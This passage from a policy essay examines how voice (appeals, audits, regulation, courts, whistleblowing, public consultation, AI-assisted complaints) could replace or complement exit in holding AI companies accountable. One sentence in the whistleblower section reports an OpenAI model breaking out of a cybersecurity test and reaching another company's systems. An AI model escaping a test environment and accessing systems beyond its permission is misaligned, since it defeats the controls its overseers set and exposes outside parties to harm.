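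An appeal also corrects only one decision at a time. If a platform's software wrongly removes 10,000 posts under a badly written rule, and users win appeals for 100 of them, the other 9,900 stay down unless the platform changes the rule. Facebook's votes could have changed a rule for everyone if enough people had taken part.

The Act covers part of what people might want to challenge about AI. Platforms rely heavily on software to find posts that break their rules, and someone whose account a model wrongly suspends can insist that a person take part in reviewing the suspension. But the right to appeal applies only to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so it does not cover private conversations with an assistant. It is also limited to decisions about particular posts and accounts, so people who wanted GPT-4o back could not have used it to challenge the model's retirement.

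## The accountability work that voice would have to take over

If people can no longer leave, or the institution no longer minds when they do, voice would have to take over the six jobs that leaving can do. No single form of voice does all of them.

| What leaving does | What could replace it | What the replacement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warns managers | Complaint records and audits | Auditors who can see inside the institution |
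| Penalises the institution | Fines, or removing the people in charge | A penalty bigger than the gain from behaving badly |
| Lets outsiders compare institutions | Published measures of performance | Measures that the institution cannot pick or fake |
| Gives people refuge | Rights that courts enforce, or asylum | Somebody powerful who will act for one person in time |
| Limits what the institution can take | Legal limits on prices and taxes | A government that can enforce them |
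| Backs up complaints | Independent courts and regulators, or binding votes | Judges, officials or voters whom the institution cannot ignore |

Some forms of voice could work better than leaving did. For example, a regulator can set a fine to match the harm, whereas a boycott costs a company what the boycotters had been spending, however large or small the harm.

Audits work only if auditors have access to the systems they examine. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2024 that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited research into the safety of their products, so outsiders who looked for problems risked a ban or a lawsuit. A company can easily distort published measures if it chooses them itself. For example, a developer that reports how many complaints it answers within a day can reach 100% by sending everyone an automatic reply.

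Price limits are weak in a different way, because the company may threaten to leave. Suppose a government caps the price of an AI assistant at $15 a month, down from $20. Each of the 500,000 subscribers costs the developer $8 a month, so it would still earn $42 million a year under the cap and has no reason to leave over this country alone. But if it expects ten larger countries to copy the cap, it may leave as a warning to them.

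In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) worry that AI companies could use threats like this to deter strict oversight in countries that depend on them. They mention Singapore, where the technology industry supplied 17.7% of GDP in 2024. Governments have some leverage too, because data centres need electricity from their grids and are hard to move.

### Why refuge is the hardest to replace

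A journalist who escapes abroad does not have to persuade anyone at home that he was right, but one who can't escape needs somebody with power over his government, or inside it, to take his side.

Voting may not help him. Suppose 900 of a town's 1,000 residents vote to let the police use AI to read the messages of a religious minority, and the minority's 100 members all vote against. The vote is fair and binding, and it leaves those 100 people worse off than no vote would have. In the model of shareholder voting, people on the losing side lost only money, often only cents. People who need refuge may lose their freedom, so they need rights that a majority cannot vote away and judges who will enforce those rights against the government.

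The judges also have to act in time. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes accountability, which exposes and punishes an abuse afterwards, from checks that stop officials from acting without someone else's agreement. The prospect of punishment may deter officials, but if it doesn't, a fine a year later won't undo the journalist's time in prison. He is safer if the police need a judge's permission before reading his messages.

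Asylum is a form of exit, so it can't help if exit has failed completely. The journalist also has no vote in the country that decides whether to grant asylum.

If every employer uses the same model, job applicants also need a kind of refuge, and a right to have a person reconsider the decision might provide it. In the earlier example, one shared model rejected 20,000 people at all five employers. One half-hour review for each of them would take 10,000 hours, or about six people's work for a year. That is affordable, but the reviews would help only if the reviewers are willing to disagree with the software.

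### Who is entitled to judge a global company?

For Grant and Keohane, accountability means that some people have the right to hold others to a standard, judge whether they have met it, and impose sanctions if they haven't. They describe two views of who should have this right. On the *delegation* view, people with power answer to whoever entrusted them with it. On the *participation* view, they answer to everyone their decisions affect.

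In a national election the two views mostly agree, because voters choose the government and also live under its laws. For a global institution they can conflict. Governments created the World Bank and pay for it, but its decisions affect poor people who had no say in setting it up. When Joseph Stiglitz, then its chief economist, antagonised the US government, he had to resign. On the delegation view this was proper accountability, because the US is one of the governments that created and fund the Bank.

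The participation view has its own problem, because global decisions affect almost everyone. Grant and Keohane point out that under this view, anyone who buys petrol would be entitled to take part in meetings of the oil cartel OPEC. They conclude that there is no global public that could hold an election, and look for more modest ways to limit abuses.

Grant and Keohane find seven ways in which people hold institutions to account in world politics. Four rely mainly on delegation: superiors discipline their staff, states supervise the organisations they set up, funders withhold money, and courts enforce the law. The other three rely on participation by investors and customers, by similar organisations, or by a wider public that can damage an institution's reputation. Firms answer to the law at home, but Grant and Keohane thought that at the global level firms faced only market pressure and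 damage to their reputations. This is no longer true everywhere, because the EU can now fine foreign platforms heavily.

Suppose a shopkeeper in Nairobi uses an assistant that runs on an American company's model. She is not a shareholder and cannot vote for the American politicians who regulate the company. Its decisions affect her, but she did not authorise it to make them. She can stop paying or complain in public, but if switching becomes too hard, she can only complain.

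Her own government might act for her, but it may have little say. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) cites a United Nations report that examined prominent international efforts to govern AI. Seven rich countries belonged to all of them, and more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

American regulation would protect her only from dangers she shares with Americans. If a model could help someone attack power stations anywhere, a US regulator that blocked it would make her safer too. But if a model gave correct advice about medicines in English and dangerous advice in Swahili, American evaluators who tested it in English would approve it. Grant and Keohane warn that even democratic governments treat noncitizens with bias, and that a government's accountability to its own citizens can work against foreigners.

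### What existing and proposed arrangements can do

In December 2026 the US Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table lists them with other arrangements that might restrain AI companies.

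| Arrangement | What it could do to a company | Who would gain sanctioning power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Replace most of the directors | The trustees |
| White House accord on AI safety | Nothing, because it is voluntary | Nobody |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Block a model, impose penalties, and make the developer liable to third parties | The government and some of the people harmed |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Refuse to let it release a model | The government |
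| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Block a dangerous model | The government |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Make it put right any retaliation against staff who warn of dangers | Staff, but only over retaliation |
| Surveys about how models should behave | Nothing, because they only consult | Nobody |

Anthropic described its trust when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Fortune, the trustees elect a majority of the company's board and may not directly own its stock. A single share, held through a company owned by the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters. Public shareholders therefore have almost no control, and customers have no vote.

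The trust can penalise managers by changing the board above them. But people can amend its powers, and OpenAI's board lost in 2023 despite having a binding vote, because the staff were ready to leave. The trust is also a form of delegation, so the shopkeeper in Nairobi has to hope that the trustees care about her, and she can't remove them if they don't.

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three proposals. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they were released or used internally. This would cover models that nobody sells, which customers can't boycott. The government could also limit how fast a model's abilities grow, or require people to keep overseeing AI research. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), companies that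 broke the rules would face civil penalties, and states could adopt stronger protections.

The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations, rather than the government, to check the models.

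The size of a penalty matters as much as the power to impose it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). One violation that lasted a year would cost at most $365 million, or about 1.5% of the $25 billion a year that OpenAI was earning in early 2026. A company might accept that fine if the violation was profitable enough.

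Regulators also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which a government agency must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and companies may go ahead if the agency misses a deadline. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and the agency has two teams that each need six weeks to review a model. The teams can finish about 17 of the 20 reviews, so about three models are released unreviewed. The companies could get more models out unreviewed by releasing them at the same time.

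For now, much of the oversight is voluntary. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September, while Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had written to the Senate that month asking for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency agreements "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

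Lawsuits can give people outside the government the power to penalize institutions. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. A court can help one person whom the majority would ignore, so it is a better refuge than a regulator who answers mainly to voters.

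The legal theorist Scott Veitch doubts that courts can do this job. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that autonomous AI is neither legal nor illegal, because it isn't a legal person and doesn't respond to punishment. But a court doesn't need to punish the software if it can make the company pay. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Veitch's other objections are harder to answer. Companies can move between countries more easily than regulators can pursue them, and governments that buy a company's surveillance technology have a reason to help keep it secret.

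### Warnings from inside and advice from outside

Staff can warn the public about dangers that no customer could see, but the law may not protect them. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told the government. The main federal law on such warnings covers only government employees. Laws for private companies generally protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, but many of the most serious dangers from AI are not yet illegal.

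A California law gives AI workers some protection, but late amendments reduced the number of people it covers, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. The Institute for Law & AI supports it mainly because it would protect people who report dangers to public safety. AIWI, which works to protect AI whistleblowers, suggests that the Act should also protect people who go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

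Such a law would make warnings more likely, but somebody else would still have to act on them. If an employee reports a dangerous model to an agency that can't block it, the company may release it anyway. Whistleblower protection is therefore worth more alongside the SAFE AI Act than by itself.

Members of the public have been able to advise on models' rules, but not to decide them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow, and trained an experimental model on the result. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries in 2025 and changed some of the rules that respondents disagreed with. Surveys like these can reveal problems that the companies' staff missed, and a well-chosen sample could represent users better than Facebook's votes did. But the companies chose the questions and decided what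 to do with the answers, and the participants could have done nothing if OpenAI had rejected every suggestion.

### What happens when complaining becomes easy

AI can help people complain when they would otherwise have said nothing. Suppose a bank wrongly charges a customer $100. She thinks a complaint has a 30% chance of success, so it is worth $30 to her, but writing it would take an evening that she values at $40. If an assistant reduces that $40 to $2, she complains.

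People were already using AI to write complaints by 2024. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by late 2024. They inferred this from changes in word use, so they could not tell who had used AI. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin and colleagues studied more than a million complaints to the same agency and found that AI-assisted ones were more likely to win relief from the financial firm.

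This advantage may not last. If firms give more to people who write well because good writing suggests a determined customer, they will stop once everyone writes well. If AI instead helps people explain what went wrong and which rule the firm broke, the advantage could last. We can't tell from the studies which effect will dominate once most people use AI.

In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues expect AI-written submissions to overwhelm public agencies. Their argument doesn't depend on fraud. When a careful letter took an evening to write, officials could treat a thousand of them as a sign of how much people cared. If each letter takes a minute, officials can no longer tell how much people care, even after checking that every writer is real.

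The open-source project curl, whose software many devices use to transfer data, had this problem with reports of security flaws. It paid people who found serious flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI-generated text. The share of genuine reports fell from over 15% in earlier years to under 5%, so volunteers had to read at least 20 reports to find a real flaw, up from about seven. In January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports, which gave people less reason to send bad ones but also less reason to look for real flaws.

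AI also helped curl in 2025, when a researcher used AI tools to find problems in its code that led to about 50 fixes. This researcher's results were helpful because the developers could check and use them. Agencies might likewise ask people for evidence, such as the bank statement that shows the wrong charge, instead of a persuasive letter.

Agencies could also use AI to read complaints. It could find that 400 customers in different cities had reported the same hidden fee, which no single official would have noticed. But it might put an unusual complaint in the wrong group, so the person who wrote it would get an answer to somebody else's problem. If AI writes the replies too, an agency could answer a million complaints without anyone in charge learning what they were about.

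Companies and governments may eventually need fewer complaints to know what people think. An AI developer could search its users' conversations for signs of annoyance, and a government could use AI to read social media. Both would get the warning that complaints used to give, but other users and citizens would not. Hashtags and petitions let people see how many others agree, which is part of why they work. In the Chinese experiment, officials answered partly because their superiors relied on complaints to learn which counties were failing. If the superiors could learn this from AI, they would have less reason to let people complain.

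### Repairing exit, or doing both

These problems are a reason to repair exit instead of replacing it with voice. A customer who can switch does not need a well-staffed regulator or a sympathetic judge. The shopkeeper in Nairobi can't vote for a member of Congress, but she can cancel as easily as someone in California. Cancelling is also harder to fake than complaining, because the company loses a payment each time. Rules that let people move their data could help the shopkeeper more than the right to comment on a document about model behaviour.

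But repairing exit restores people's influence only over institutions that still need them. It does nothing for a job applicant who was never a customer, and little for a nurse whom every hospital could replace with software. It may also help the most demanding customers leave, so that the institution no longer hears their complaints, as happened with the parents in Hirschman's example.

Exit and voice together can deter misconduct that neither would deter alone. Suppose an AI developer earns $50 million a year by secretly steering shopkeepers towards suppliers that pay it, and an auditor has a 20% chance of finding out each year. A $200 million fine would cost the developer an average of $40 million a year, which is less than it earns from the steering. If customers could switch easily and the news drove away $100 million worth of them, the average loss would be $20 million a year, which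 is also too little to stop it. With both the fine and easy switching, the average loss would be $60 million a year, so the developer would do better to stop.

Making it easier to leave a developer can also conflict with regulating it. The surest way to let people leave is to publish the developer's model weights, as some of GPT-4o's admirers want OpenAI to do. But a regulator who later found the model dangerous could not recall the copies. Lawmakers can avoid much of this conflict by requiring developers to let customers take their history and settings to a rival. The shopkeeper could then change assistants without a model being published, and a regulator could still block a dangerous one.
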